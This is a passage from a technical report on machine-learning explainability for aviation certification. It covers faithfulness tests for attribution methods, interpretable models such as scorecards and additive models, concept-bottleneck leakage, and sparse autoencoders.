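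An explanation approved for one version of a model is weak evidence of how its retrained successor works, even if both have the same test score. Suppose the certification file shows that the horn model uses altimeter B, so the safety assessment accepts a failure of altimeter A. A retrained version might use A instead, pass every test on recorded flights, and stay silent when A fails. Before relying on the old approval, the applicant would have to run the same explanation method with the same settings on the new weights, and repeat the test with altimeter A stuck.

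## Testing whether an explanation is faithful

The horn's developer can check an explanation by making altimeter A stick, because the model has two inputs and a formula short enough to read. Nobody can read a runway network this way, so engineers have no list of its true reasons to compare with a heat map. If they had one, they wouldn't need the heat map, as Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. According to *XAI-Units* (2025), most measures show only roughly how explanation methods compare with each other when the true attributions are unknown.

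Engineers test faithfulness indirectly, by predicting what should happen if the explanation is right and checking whether it does. For example, if an explanation highlights certain pixels, covering them should change the output.

### Deleting and inserting features

A deletion test starts with the original input and replaces its features one at a time, from the highest-ranked down. If the ranking is faithful, the model's score should fall quickly. An insertion test starts with an empty input, such as a blurred photograph, and restores the features in the same order, so the score should rise quickly. Engineers usually summarise each test by the area under the score curve and compare it with the area for a random order.

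The result of a deletion test depends on what replaces the deleted feature. The fire alarm's score is f = min(x₁ + 2·x₂, 2), with smoke (x₁) at 1 and heat (x₂) at 2. Occlusion, Shapley values, integrated gradients and LIME all rank heat first, so the test replaces heat first.

| Replacement for heat | x₁ + 2·x₂ | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Falls from 2 to 1 | Pass |
| 1 | 3 | Stays at 2 | Fail |

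The same ranking of the same model passes one test and fails the other. Both replacements are plausible, since 1 could be the average heat reading in the building's records. Insertion has the same problem, because restoring heat from (0, 0) immediately raises the score from 0 to 2, but at (1, 1) the score is already 2 and no ranking can raise it. The engineer should choose the replacement to suit the question, such as 0 if the concern is a failed sensor that reads zero.

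A measure called infidelity uses the sizes of the attributions as well as their order. It is the average of

(φ·I − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²

where φ is the list of attributions, expressed as slopes, and I is the change that the engineer subtracts from the input. Low infidelity means that the attributions correctly predict how far the score falls. The table compares the alarm's gradients, (0, 0), with its Shapley values divided by the readings, (0.5, 0.75).

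| Change I | Actual fall | Squared error, gradients | Squared error, Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.01, 0.01) | 0 | 0 | 0.00016 |
| (1, 2) | 2 | 4 | 0 |

Gradients score better than Shapley values when the engineer tests with slight noise, but worse when the engineer removes both readings. Sarpong and Commey give a formula for the attribution with the lowest infidelity under any fixed distribution of input changes, so the ideal attribution depends on which changes the engineer chooses.

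Two other common measures apply to explanations that only name the important features. Sufficiency is how much of the score remains when the engineer keeps only those features, and comprehensiveness is how far the score falls when the engineer removes them. Suppose another alarm adds 0.6 to its score if at least one of two smoke detectors triggers, and 0.4 if a heat sensor does. All three have triggered, so the score is 1.

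| Explanation | Score with this sensor alone | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke detector 1 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Heat sensor | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The smoke detector is the better explanation by sufficiency, but the heat sensor is better by comprehensiveness. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* proves that any two of these three measures can rank two explanations in opposite orders.

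Tests of faithfulness on real networks can rank the same explanation methods differently. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) scored four attribution methods on 10,000 small photographs. Gradient × input came first when they replaced deleted pixels with the average colour, but SHAP came first when they used random colours. They also tried deleting the lowest-ranked pixels first, which should hardly affect the output if the ranking is faithful. This reversed the order of the methods and gave one of the best scores to an edge detector, which outlines shapes without using the network. Edge detectors rank flat areas of colour low, and overwriting those areas removes little information from the picture.

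The rankings also varied from one photograph to the next. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking for every image and 0 means chance, the highest agreement was 0.48, and researchers often treat anything below 0.65 as unreliable. A method's average score is therefore weak evidence about any one heat map, but EASA's EXP-17 requires a valid explanation for each relevant output. Tomsett and colleagues used a single network and say their results prove only that such measures can be unreliable.

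### Retraining after removal

Another weakness of deletion is that the network was never trained on photographs with grey holes. Its output may change because the picture is unusual, not because the deleted part was important.

Hooker and colleagues measured how large this effect can be. Their network classified 76.68 per cent of ordinary test photographs correctly, but only 0.5 per cent after they replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels with the average colour. Networks they trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53 per cent, so most of the useful information had survived.

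Their solution, ROAR (remove and retrain), has four steps:

1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image with the explanation method.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered images.
4. Compare their accuracy with that of networks trained after random removal. A good ranking should reduce accuracy more.

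The test requires a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues made 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each. Gradients, integrated gradients and Guided Backprop (a variant of gradients that discards negative values on the way back through the network) all did worse than random removal. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares SmoothGrad's noisy gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, did far better than random removal.

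These striking results come from retrained networks, not the ones that the method explained. For the horn model that uses only altimeter A, a faithful explanation ranks A first. If the engineer deletes A from the records and retrains, the new model uses B and loses no accuracy, so ROAR gives the faithful explanation a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature has been removed, so they test several levels of removal. That doesn't help with two altimeters, because once both are removed all rankings get the same score. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are often nearly as redundant as the two altimeters.

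Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that a heat map's ROAR score can also improve when the map gains no information about the network. The figures here are from the 2026 version of their paper. They removed half of each picture in a set of bird photographs and retrained. Accuracy was 71 per cent when they removed scattered random pixels but 28 per cent when they removed one random rectangle, although neither choice used any information about the network. They then blurred real heat maps, which can't add information about the network either. Blurring improved the ROAR score in 74 of 81 comparisons with one filter and 76 with another. It improved the score on ROAD, a variant designed to reduce such distortions, in 76 and 78 comparisons respectively.

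ROAR's bias toward solid patches may partly explain why VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared did well on it, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that both tend to remove whole objects. In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) tested VarGrad and plain SmoothGrad with other faithfulness measures and found no substantial improvement. They describe this as contrary to Hooker and colleagues' findings, but the two studies agree on plain SmoothGrad.

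### Randomising the weights

Some explanations fail a more basic test because they hardly depend on the model. A method could explain the fire alarm by repeating its readings, (1, 2). It would rank heat first, as SHAP does, and pass the deletion test with a replacement of 0. But it would also give (1, 2) for an alarm that multiplied smoke by five and ignored heat. An engineer who changes the weights and sees the same attributions can conclude that the method doesn't describe the model.

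In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the trained weights of image networks with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down, and compared the heat maps at each stage with the original. The maps from gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but those from Guided Backprop did not, even when the whole network was random. Neither did those from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backprop by Grad-CAM.

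In a second test, networks were trained on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95 per cent of those labels. For a picture of a handwritten zero, Guided Backprop still highlighted most of the digit.

In the integrated gradients maps, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, but the signed attributions lost their correlation with the originals almost immediately. Someone judging the maps by eye could easily have thought that nothing had changed.

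Later papers questioned what a failure means. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a digit is the only object in its image, so a correct map for a random network might highlight it too. They built tasks in which the maps for trained and random networks should differ. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backprop passed this test, highlighting both photographs for a random network and only the espresso for the trained one. Although the evidence consists of example maps, it shows that the result depends on the task. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the result also depends on how the engineer randomises the weights.

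Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) make two further objections in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They prove that when the check uses a standard measure of image similarity, maps of unrelated noise score close to the best possible result, which gives noisy methods such as gradients an advantage. They also argue that some maps should stay similar when only the upper layers are randomized. For example, if the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the upper layers cannot either, so a faithful map will leave the lake dark both before and after the randomization.

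Binder and colleagues' second objection is sound for partly randomised networks, but it doesn't explain why Guided Backprop's maps stayed the same when every weight was random. They also found that Guided Backprop clearly beat gradients in an occlusion test that replaced image patches with blurred ones. This is weak support for Guided Backprop, because the results of such tests depend on what replaces the patches.

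Sarpong and Commey call the randomisation checks necessary but not sufficient. Even the claim that they are necessary needs qualifying, because an unchanged map counts against a method only if the network's output has really changed and the picture contains something that the trained network should treat differently than a randomised network would. A photograph of a single runway surrounded by grass would therefore be a poor test for the runway network, and one with a parallel taxiway would be better.

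### Planting a known rule

Engineers can also test explanations against a known answer, usually by generating data from a rule they chose. *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) explains the main pitfall. Even if the labels depend only on features A and B, an accurate model may instead use features C and D, which are correlated with them. A faithful explanation would then name C and D, and a benchmark with A and B as the correct answer would mark it wrong.

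OpenXAI, an open-source benchmark by Agarwal and colleagues, uses synthetic data in which all the features are independent. The data has 5,000 cases with 20 features, grouped into well-separated clusters, and a random selection of features determines the labels in each cluster. Agarwal and colleagues prove that any accurate model trained on such data must follow the rule that generated the labels. The benchmark tests six explanation methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, alongside random attributions. It also includes seven real tabular datasets, where the true reasons are generally unknown. The proof is useful for comparing methods, but it requires independent features, and the pixels of a runway photograph are not independent.

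When researchers plant a rule in image or text data, it's safer to check that the model learned it before testing the explanation. Sarpong and Commey describe a protocol for text in which researchers plant a shortcut word in the training data, verify that the trained model uses it, and see whether the explanation ranks it near the top. An applicant could do the same for a network that estimates runway keypoints by adding a small white square to the corner of half the training images and moving the labelled keypoints in those images ten pixels to the left. If adding the square to a new photograph then moves the estimated keypoints ten pixels left, the network uses the square, and a heat map that doesn't highlight the square is wrong.

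Planting a feature, such as a white square, and checking whether an explanation method finds it is the most convincing way to reject a method, because the engineer has made the network rely on that feature and confirmed it by experiment. Passing the test is weaker evidence that the method is faithful. A method that can find a white square might miss a network's reliance on haze, which is spread over the whole picture. The test also uses a different network from the one that will fly.

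A related test is to change something inside a network and compare the effect with the attribution. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) did this with 116 internal features of a language model. In its linear set-up, SHAP values correlated with the size of the effects at 0.26, but their correlation with the direction, −0.05, was indistinguishable from zero. The weights of a simple linear classifier correlated with the direction at 0.41. SHAP was therefore somewhat useful for finding features that mattered, but not for telling whether they raised or lowered the output.

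### Combining many measures

Every test has its own bias, and an applicant who runs many tests may not cancel the biases out, because measures of the same property can disagree about how well an explanation method performs. Klein and colleagues applied 20 measures of faithfulness, robustness and complexity to 17 explanation methods, on photographs, 3D scans and other data. For each method, they checked whether measures of the same property ranked it more consistently than chance. On images, the measures did so in a large majority of cases for Kernel SHAP and two related methods, but in only about 27 per cent of cases for occlusion and three others.

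They recommend using many measures and reporting the disagreement along with the average rank. Reporting the disagreement is good advice, but the average has the same drawback as an average of conflicting explanations. The ranking of the alarm's sensors passes one deletion test and fails the other, and an assessor who was told only that it is half faithful would learn nothing about either case.

Additional tests are more useful when they include explanations known to be worthless. In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023) compared 14 evaluation measures on nine real explanation methods and three dummies, such as random heat maps. They used the dummies to expose weaknesses in how the measures rank methods. If a random map scores better than the applicant's explanation, either the explanation or the measure is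 faulty, and the assessor shouldn't accept the score until someone finds out which.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* applies its argument about an explanation's purpose to a procedure that an American bank proposed for choosing which reasons to give when refusing credit. The procedure ranks sets of reasons by their average Shapley contribution. The legal setting supports some of the procedure's choices, but the mathematical properties of Shapley values don't justify the rest. An aviation applicant could similarly start from the need recorded under EXP-02.

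### Comparing heat maps with experts' markings

Medical researchers often compare heat maps with the areas that radiologists mark. *MedicalPatchNet*, a study of chest X-rays, uses two common measures. The hit rate is the proportion of images in which the brightest point of the map falls inside the marked area. The overlap is the area shared by the map and the marking, divided by the total area they cover together.

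Elangovan and Ting summarise two influential studies. Saporta and colleagues (2022) tested seven explanation methods, including Grad-CAM, and found that all were significantly worse than radiologists at locating abnormalities on chest X-rays, and the gap varied by disease. Arun and colleagues (2021) found that heat maps from the InceptionV3 network were more useful than those from DenseNet-121, and that maps from different networks matched poorly.

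These are good reasons not to use a heat map to find a tumour. They don't show that the maps were unfaithful, because the radiologists marked where the disease was, not what the network used. Suppose a network detects pneumonia from a metal marker that one hospital puts in the corner of its X-rays. A faithful map would highlight the marker and have no overlap with the diseased lung, while a map that wrongly highlighted the lung would get an excellent score. Even a sound network can have a faithful map with a low score. If the radiologist outlines an area of 1,000 pixels and the network uses only 100 of them along its edge, the overlap is 0.1.

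Clinicians' opinions have the same limitation. In *PulmoX-Net*, clinicians reviewed 100 heat maps from X-rays that the network had classified correctly and rated them 4.39 out of 5 on average. The study accurately calls this a plausibility score. An assessor might learn more from the 9 per cent of maps in which the clinicians saw image artefacts highlighted, because an engineer could cover those artefacts and see whether the diagnosis changed.

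Markings are evidence that an explanation is faithful only when the network needed the marked area to succeed. Yona and Greenfeld designed the espresso task to meet this condition, but ordinary X-rays don't.

### Rejecting and confirming an explanation

Most of these tests can reject an explanation, or the method that produced it, but only under certain conditions.

| Test | A failure counts against the explanation if |
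|---|---|
| Deletion or insertion | The replacement suits the question and the altered input is realistic |
| ROAR | No remaining feature carries the same information |
| Random weights | The output changed and the correct map should have changed too |
| Planted rule | An experiment confirmed that the network uses the rule |
| Expert's marking | The network could not have succeeded without the marked area |

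None of the tests can confirm that an explanation is faithful in general. An engineer can confirm a narrow claim by running the model. For example, the engineer can set the heat sensor's reading to zero and check that the fire alarm's score falls by 1. But then the evidence comes from the run, and the engineer has used the attribution only to choose what to test. An engineer can't test every combination of pixels in a runway image, and an explanation is most useful for the untested combinations.

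An applicant can establish how often an explanation method passes a stated test. The test suggested earlier for the runway network covers the pixels marked as decisive and checks that the estimated position moves. The applicant should also specify what covers the pixels, and should cover a patch of the same size and shape elsewhere in the image, which should move the estimate less. If the heat maps passed on all 300 randomly chosen images, the assessor could be 95 per cent confident that they would fail on fewer than about 1 per cent of images from the same source. Like the network's own accuracy, this is a success rate on a sample, and it doesn't show which of the untested heat maps are wrong.

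## Choosing a model that can be read directly

Engineers need tests of faithfulness only because a post-hoc explanation is separate from the model it describes. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that developers should avoid this problem by building inherently interpretable models. If an explanation matched the model on every input, it could replace the model. An explanation simpler than the model must therefore be wrong somewhere. One that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and its users generally can't tell which cases those are.

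Even an explanation that matches all of a model's outputs may misdescribe how the model produces them. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores from COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race, except through race's correlation with age and criminal history. The simple model could therefore have approximated the scores while using a feature that COMPAS ignores.

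The argument is strongest against explanations meant to stand in for a whole model. An answer to a narrow question can be exactly right, for example that the fire alarm's score falls by 1 if the heat sensor reads zero. An answer like that may be enough for someone who was refused a loan, but not for a certifier, who has to approve the whole model.

### Scoring systems, rule lists and additive models

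A scoring system, like the lending scorecard, adds up a few whole-number points. Rudin's five-item example predicts whether someone will be arrested within three years of leaving prison. A 22-year-old with two prior arrests, neither for breaking a local ordinance, gets one point for being aged 18 to 24 and one for having at least two arrests. The predicted risk is 1/(1 + e^(1 − score)), which is 73.1 per cent for this person's score of 2.

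An algorithm called RiskSLIM chose the items and points from data. It minimises

average loss + λ·(number of items with nonzero points)

where each item's points must be a whole number from −10 to 10, and λ sets how much accuracy the developer will give up to drop an item. With 20 candidate items there are 21²⁰, or about 3 × 10²⁶, possible scorecards. RiskSLIM can find the best one, or nearly the best, within minutes if the number of variables is moderate. Rounding the weights of an ordinary logistic regression is quicker but tends to give less accurate scorecards.

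A rule list is a series of if-then rules, of which the first that applies decides the output. The CORELS algorithm produced this one to predict arrest within two years:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
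4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS also penalises the length of its rule list, with a penalty of λ per rule. When λ is 0.01, it adds a rule only if the rule cuts the training error by at least one percentage point.

On data from Broward County, Florida, this list had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of the inputs, about 73 per cent of COMPAS forms will contain a mistake. But the comparison is weak evidence about complex machine learning. Rudin acknowledges that experts designed COMPAS by hand and that it is a black box only because its owner keeps it secret.

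A generalised additive model replaces the points with curves:

log(p/(1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ)

Here p is the predicted risk, β₀ is a starting value, and each fⱼ is a graph showing how much one feature adds or subtracts. The graph for age can fall and then level off, a shape that a fixed number of points per year cannot represent. An explainable boosting machine (EBM), which Microsoft Research developed, is a model of this type that builds its graphs from many small decision trees. It can also include terms for pairs of features, which a developer can display as heat maps.

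Because the model adds up the features' contributions, explanation methods have fewer ways to produce different results. If the model has no pair terms, occlusion and Shapley values with the same baseline give identical attributions for its score, and both can be read off the graphs.

### What the pneumonia model learned about asthma

In the mid-1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that neural networks were the most accurate, but that a system that learned readable rules had found that patients with asthma were less likely to die. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they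 died less often than other patients. Using this pattern to decide whom to send home could have killed patients with asthma.

The researchers could have corrected what the neural network had learned about asthma. They chose logistic regression instead because they didn't know what else the network had learned. For example, it might have predicted lower risk for pregnant women, if they also got more aggressive care.

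Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with an additive model of 46 features and ten pairs of features, using data on 14,199 patients. The model gives each patient a total score, and the average risk of about 10 per cent corresponds to a total of −2.2. Being 86 years old adds about 0.35, and a fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1. If everything else contributes zero, a patient with both has a total of at least about −0.85, or a risk of at least about 30 per cent.

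The graph for asthma again showed a lower risk. An expert can delete that graph, or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Each graph averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one doesn't shift the average score. The test patients with asthma had received the same intensive care, so the correction would probably make the model look less accurate on the test set, and testing alone would then favour the dangerous, uncorrected version.

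The graphs also revealed problems that the earlier study had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower risk, possibly for the same reason as asthma. The heart-rate graph was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute because the data contained no heart rates in that range. Someone had apparently recorded all normal heart rates as zero.

Deleting the asthma graph only partly repairs the model. It makes asthma neutral, although untreated asthmatics are at higher risk, and the data can't show how much higher because the asthmatics in them were usually treated intensively. Features correlated with asthma may also still carry some of the effect. Caruana and colleagues warn that their graphs show correlations, not causes, and that adding or removing features would change them. Whether a graph needs correcting also depends on how people will use the model. In a later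 talk, Caruana (2022) called the original version correct for a health insurer, which wants to predict the outcomes of patients who receive the usual care.

### The cost in accuracy on tables

Using a readable model did not reduce predictive performance in the pneumonia study. Such studies usually measure performance by AUC, which here is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. The additive model with pairs scored 0.858, compared with 0.849 for boosted trees, 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. On a larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, it tied with boosted trees at 0.783.

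Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) claims more narrowly that they generally don't conflict for tabular data with noisy outcomes, such as whether someone will reoffend. Noise keeps complex models from being much more accurate than simple ones, and where many models are about equally accurate, a simple one is likely to be among them. She adds that complex neural networks haven't made noticeable progress on many noisy problems "because they can't".

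Recent comparisons are less favourable to readable models. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) selected 51 real datasets by hand from 1,053 for *TabArena*, a public benchmark that ranks methods by Elo rating. A lead of 400 Elo points means an expected win on 91 per cent of datasets. *TabAbax* (2026) reprints the leaderboard from October 2026. The third column below applies the Elo formula to the ratings, and the last gives each method's average gap to the best method on each dataset.

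| Method | Elo | Expected wins against tuned EBM | Gap to best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (pretrained neural network) | 1,957 | 99% | 4.4% |
| XGBoost, tuned | 1,336 | 66% | 18.1% |
| EBM, tuned | 1,220 | – | 21.2% |
| XGBoost, default settings | 1,209 | 48% | 20.8% |
| Linear model, tuned | 949 | 17% | 34.6% |

*Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes EBM's accuracy as comparable to XGBoost's. That is fair for XGBoost with default settings, but tuned XGBoost is more accurate. Its lead is wider on the 13 datasets where the task is to predict a quantity, and it should beat EBM on those about 86 per cent of the time. The top models on the leaderboard are now neural networks pretrained on large numbers of tables. Their results are hard to reconcile with Rudin's "because they can't", although the leaderboard doesn't separate noisy datasets from clean ones.

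Elo measures how often a method wins, and the margins can be small. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.917 for a black box and 0.900 for an additive model, and says its results lean against Rudin. But its additive model used smooth curves called splines, and Caruana and colleagues found that using splines instead of tree-built graphs lost most of the advantage over logistic regression. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), a study of donor-kidney allocation, found that the readable model was 1.4 percentage points less accurate than XGBoost, mostly because of more false positives. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes an earlier comparison on 16 biopharmaceutical tasks that also found a limited loss in performance from using readable models.

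A developer may have to try several readable models to keep the loss of accuracy small. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines (EBM) and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, were best at predicting quantities, but there was no stable ranking for yes-or-no outcomes. The methods that explicitly sought the smallest models took much longer to train.

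*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) points out that Rudin's position replaces a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy with one between interpretability and specialist labour, since experts have to design the features and constraints. Rudin accepts that the effort is significant but considers it preferable to a flawed model in a high-stakes system. In her work on the New York power grid, she found that algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1 per cent, and that reading the models and then correcting the data improved accuracy much more than changing the algorithm did.

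### Images, sound and text

A scorecard for the runway camera would need points for 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. Anyone could read the points, but no pixel has a fixed meaning, because the same one might show grass in one photograph and the runway edge in the next. The same is true of a single sample in a sound recording or the fourteenth word of a document. Developers therefore have the network find larger, more meaningful units, and they make only the last step readable.

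Prototype networks classify an image by comparing parts of it with stored parts of training images. In Rudin's example, a network classifies a photograph as a clay-coloured sparrow because the bird's head, throat and feathers resemble those of other clay-coloured sparrows in the training images. The score for each species is the weighted sum of these similarities, so the matches are part of the computation.

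But an ordinary deep network still calculates the similarities, and what it treats as similar may not make sense to a person. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) shows a prototype that matches both heads and wings. It also reports that, on bird photographs, ProtoPool was more accurate than the original ProtoPNet, at 85.5 per cent against 79.2, but had lower average purity, at 0.35 against 0.44. Purity is roughly how consistently a prototype matches the same part of the bird. In *OPAL* (2026), removing two components of a prototype network barely changed its accuracy but made its prototypes markedly less consistent. An assessor therefore can't take high accuracy as evidence that the prototypes mean anything.

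A concept bottleneck model bases its decision on named concepts. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) describes it as two functions, one that predicts concepts from the input, c = g(x), and one that predicts the label from the concepts, y = f(c). A runway detector might first estimate whether threshold markings and edge lights are visible, then use only those estimates to decide whether there is a runway. An engineer could change "markings visible" to "no" and see whether the decision changes.

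However, the concepts can carry hidden information, a problem known as leakage. Suppose the detector gives "markings visible" a value of 0.93 for an ordinary runway and 0.91 when there is a taxiway beside it. Both values look like "yes" to a reader, but the second function can learn to treat 0.91 as a code for the taxiway. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a real case in which a model that classified people as male or female had encoded the name of a basketball team in the concept "young".

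Forcing each concept to be exactly yes or no stops the network from encoding extra information in decimal values. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that some leakage remains, because the network can still use combinations of answers as a code, for example by reporting edge lights in daylight whenever it sees a taxiway. The restriction can also reduce accuracy. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) warns that a model made to rely only on the chosen concepts can perform substantially worse if they leave out something the task requires.

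Engineers can test for leakage by shuffling the concept labels among the training images and retraining. The shuffled labels carry no information about the images, so a model that relied only on the concepts' meanings would do no better than chance. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), a new design showed no sign of leakage in this and a related test, while an older one leaked strongly. Engineers still need to check a low leakage score against the model's design, because *Measuring What Matters* (2026) found that one model scored almost zero by bypassing its concepts and predicting the final label directly from the image.

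Rudin reported in 2018 that prototype networks were about as accurate as the networks they were based on. But *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) says that matching the accuracy of black boxes is still an unsolved problem and that black boxes typically do better on images. Rudin herself wrote in 2025 that extremely complex networks dominate both vision and language.

### Readable models that are too large to read

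Caruana and colleagues' model for predicting hospital readmission has 4,456 terms, which they considered too many to examine as a whole. They showed the terms that mattered most for individual patients, usually fewer than 100. These explanations are faithful because the terms are part of the sum the model computes. But each explanation covers only one patient, so a certifier gets the same partial view of the model as from a set of heat maps.

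A certification project may still be able to read the whole model, since 4,456 graphs at five minutes each would take about nine working weeks. Judging the graphs' combined effect is harder. A hundred terms that each add 0.03 to the log-odds look negligible one at a time, but together they raise a patient's risk from 10 per cent to 69 per cent. Penalising model size during training, as CORELS and RiskSLIM do, helps if the smaller model is accurate enough.

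### When to choose a readable model

A readable model is the better choice when its inputs are measured quantities with a clear meaning, an expert can review every term, and it meets the performance requirement. It doesn't have to be the best-performing model. If a warning system must catch 95 per cent of faults and a scorecard catches 96, anyone proposing a network that catches 97 has to show that the extra point is worth losing a model that people can check.

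Rudin proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, regulators should forbid a black box if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. As a milder alternative, she proposes requiring developers to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. An assessor could reasonably ask for that report now. It should cover well-tuned EBMs and optimised scorecards, since comparing the black box only with a plain linear model would exaggerate the accuracy lost by choosing an interpretable model. The runway system would probably still need a neural network, perhaps with readable code checking its output.

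A readable model is its own explanation, so the explanation is faithful to the model. Readability also makes some proofs easy. If the three graphs of an additive model peak at 0.4, 0.3 and 1.2, no input can raise the score more than 1.9 above its starting value. In the altimeter example, an assessor who reads w = 1 knows that the model ignores altimeter B, without running any attribution method.

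The applicant must still show that what the model computes is right. Caruana and colleagues' age graph jumps at 67 and again at 86. They suggest that the first jump may reflect retirement and the second may be an artefact, but they could not confirm either. A reviewer can see the jump at 86 but has no requirement to check it against, much like a reviewer looking at a network weight of 0.0173. The applicant would need to justify the jump with new data or medical evidence, or remove it and retest the model.

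The data must also cover the operational design domain. The gap in heart rates was visible on the graph, but a reader can't see the effect of a condition that no feature records. TabArena doesn't test for this problem, because it uses random samples from the same source as the training data and leaves out changes in conditions. The applicant also has to show that the sensors supply the quantities the features are named for, and that the software implements the approved points or graphs correctly. EASA's initial limit of Level C for supervised learning would still apply, since fitting a scorecard to past cases with known outcomes is supervised learning.

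## Looking inside the network for the computation itself

A runway camera supplies only pixels, so an engineer who wants to understand the network's computation has to look for meaningful quantities between the pixels and the answer. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to do this by identifying the features and computations inside a trained network.

Examining the network's computation could answer questions that a heat map leaves open. Suppose a faithful heat map highlights the near end of the runway. The network may be measuring the edges of the white threshold markings there, or it may be recognising how one flight simulator draws tarmac. Both computations use the same pixels and could produce the same heat map, but only the first is likely to work at a real airport.

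### Features as directions

Each layer of a network turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, called activations. Software can record all of them, but it's hard to say what they mean. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The most famous example, which Cammarata recounts in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, is a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so the concepts have to share neurons.

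On this view, each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. In this section, "feature" means such a direction, not an input such as smoke or heat. In a layer with two neurons, the feature for threshold markings might be (0.6, 0.8), so each unit of "markings" adds 0.6 to the first neuron and 0.8 to the second. Dictionary learning searches for a set of directions, usually more than there are neurons, so that software can rebuild each recorded activation from just a few of them.

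A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that learns such a dictionary. It takes an activation h, calculates a strength for each feature, and rebuilds the activation from those strengths:

z = max(0, W₁·h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂·z + b₂

The columns of W₂ are the feature directions, and z holds their strengths. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + α·Σ zⱼ

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second pushes most strengths to zero, and α sets the balance between the two. A variant called TopK keeps only the k largest strengths instead.

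Suppose the dictionary contains runway edges (1, 0), haze (0, 1) and threshold markings (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (3, 4). Three units of edges plus four of haze rebuild it exactly, and so do five units of markings. The penalty is 7α for edges plus haze and 5α for markings, so training favours markings. If the photograph really showed a runway edge in haze, that reading is wrong, and the mistake can't be detected from the reconstruction error, which is zero.

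More data doesn't always help. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that if two features always occur together in the data, no method based on reconstruction alone can reliably separate them. A dictionary for runway images might therefore contain a single feature for "markings on tarmac", which wouldn't show whether the network needs the markings or the tarmac.

### Interventions and circuits

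Engineers usually name a feature by looking at the image patches that activate it most strongly. The name is plausible but might be wrong, and the network might not use the feature. Engineers can test this by changing the activations and seeing what happens to the output.

One way to do this is activation patching, which Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. Suppose the network places a runway corner at pixel 100 in a photograph, and at pixel 108 in a copy with the threshold markings painted out. An engineer runs the network on the original again, but replaces one component's activation with its activation from the copy. If the estimate moves to 107, the original estimate depended on that component's information. The engineer can also put the component's original activation into the run on the copy. If the estimate returns to about 100, that activation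 is enough to restore the answer.

Redundancy complicates the first test because, if two components both carry the position of the markings, replacing only one may change nothing. The result also depends on the choice of replacement, as it does when engineers delete pixels from a photograph.

A circuit is a set of components and connections that can largely reproduce one behaviour of the network. Some software finds circuits by repeatedly removing the connections that affect the output least. An engineer then tries to work out what each remaining part does.

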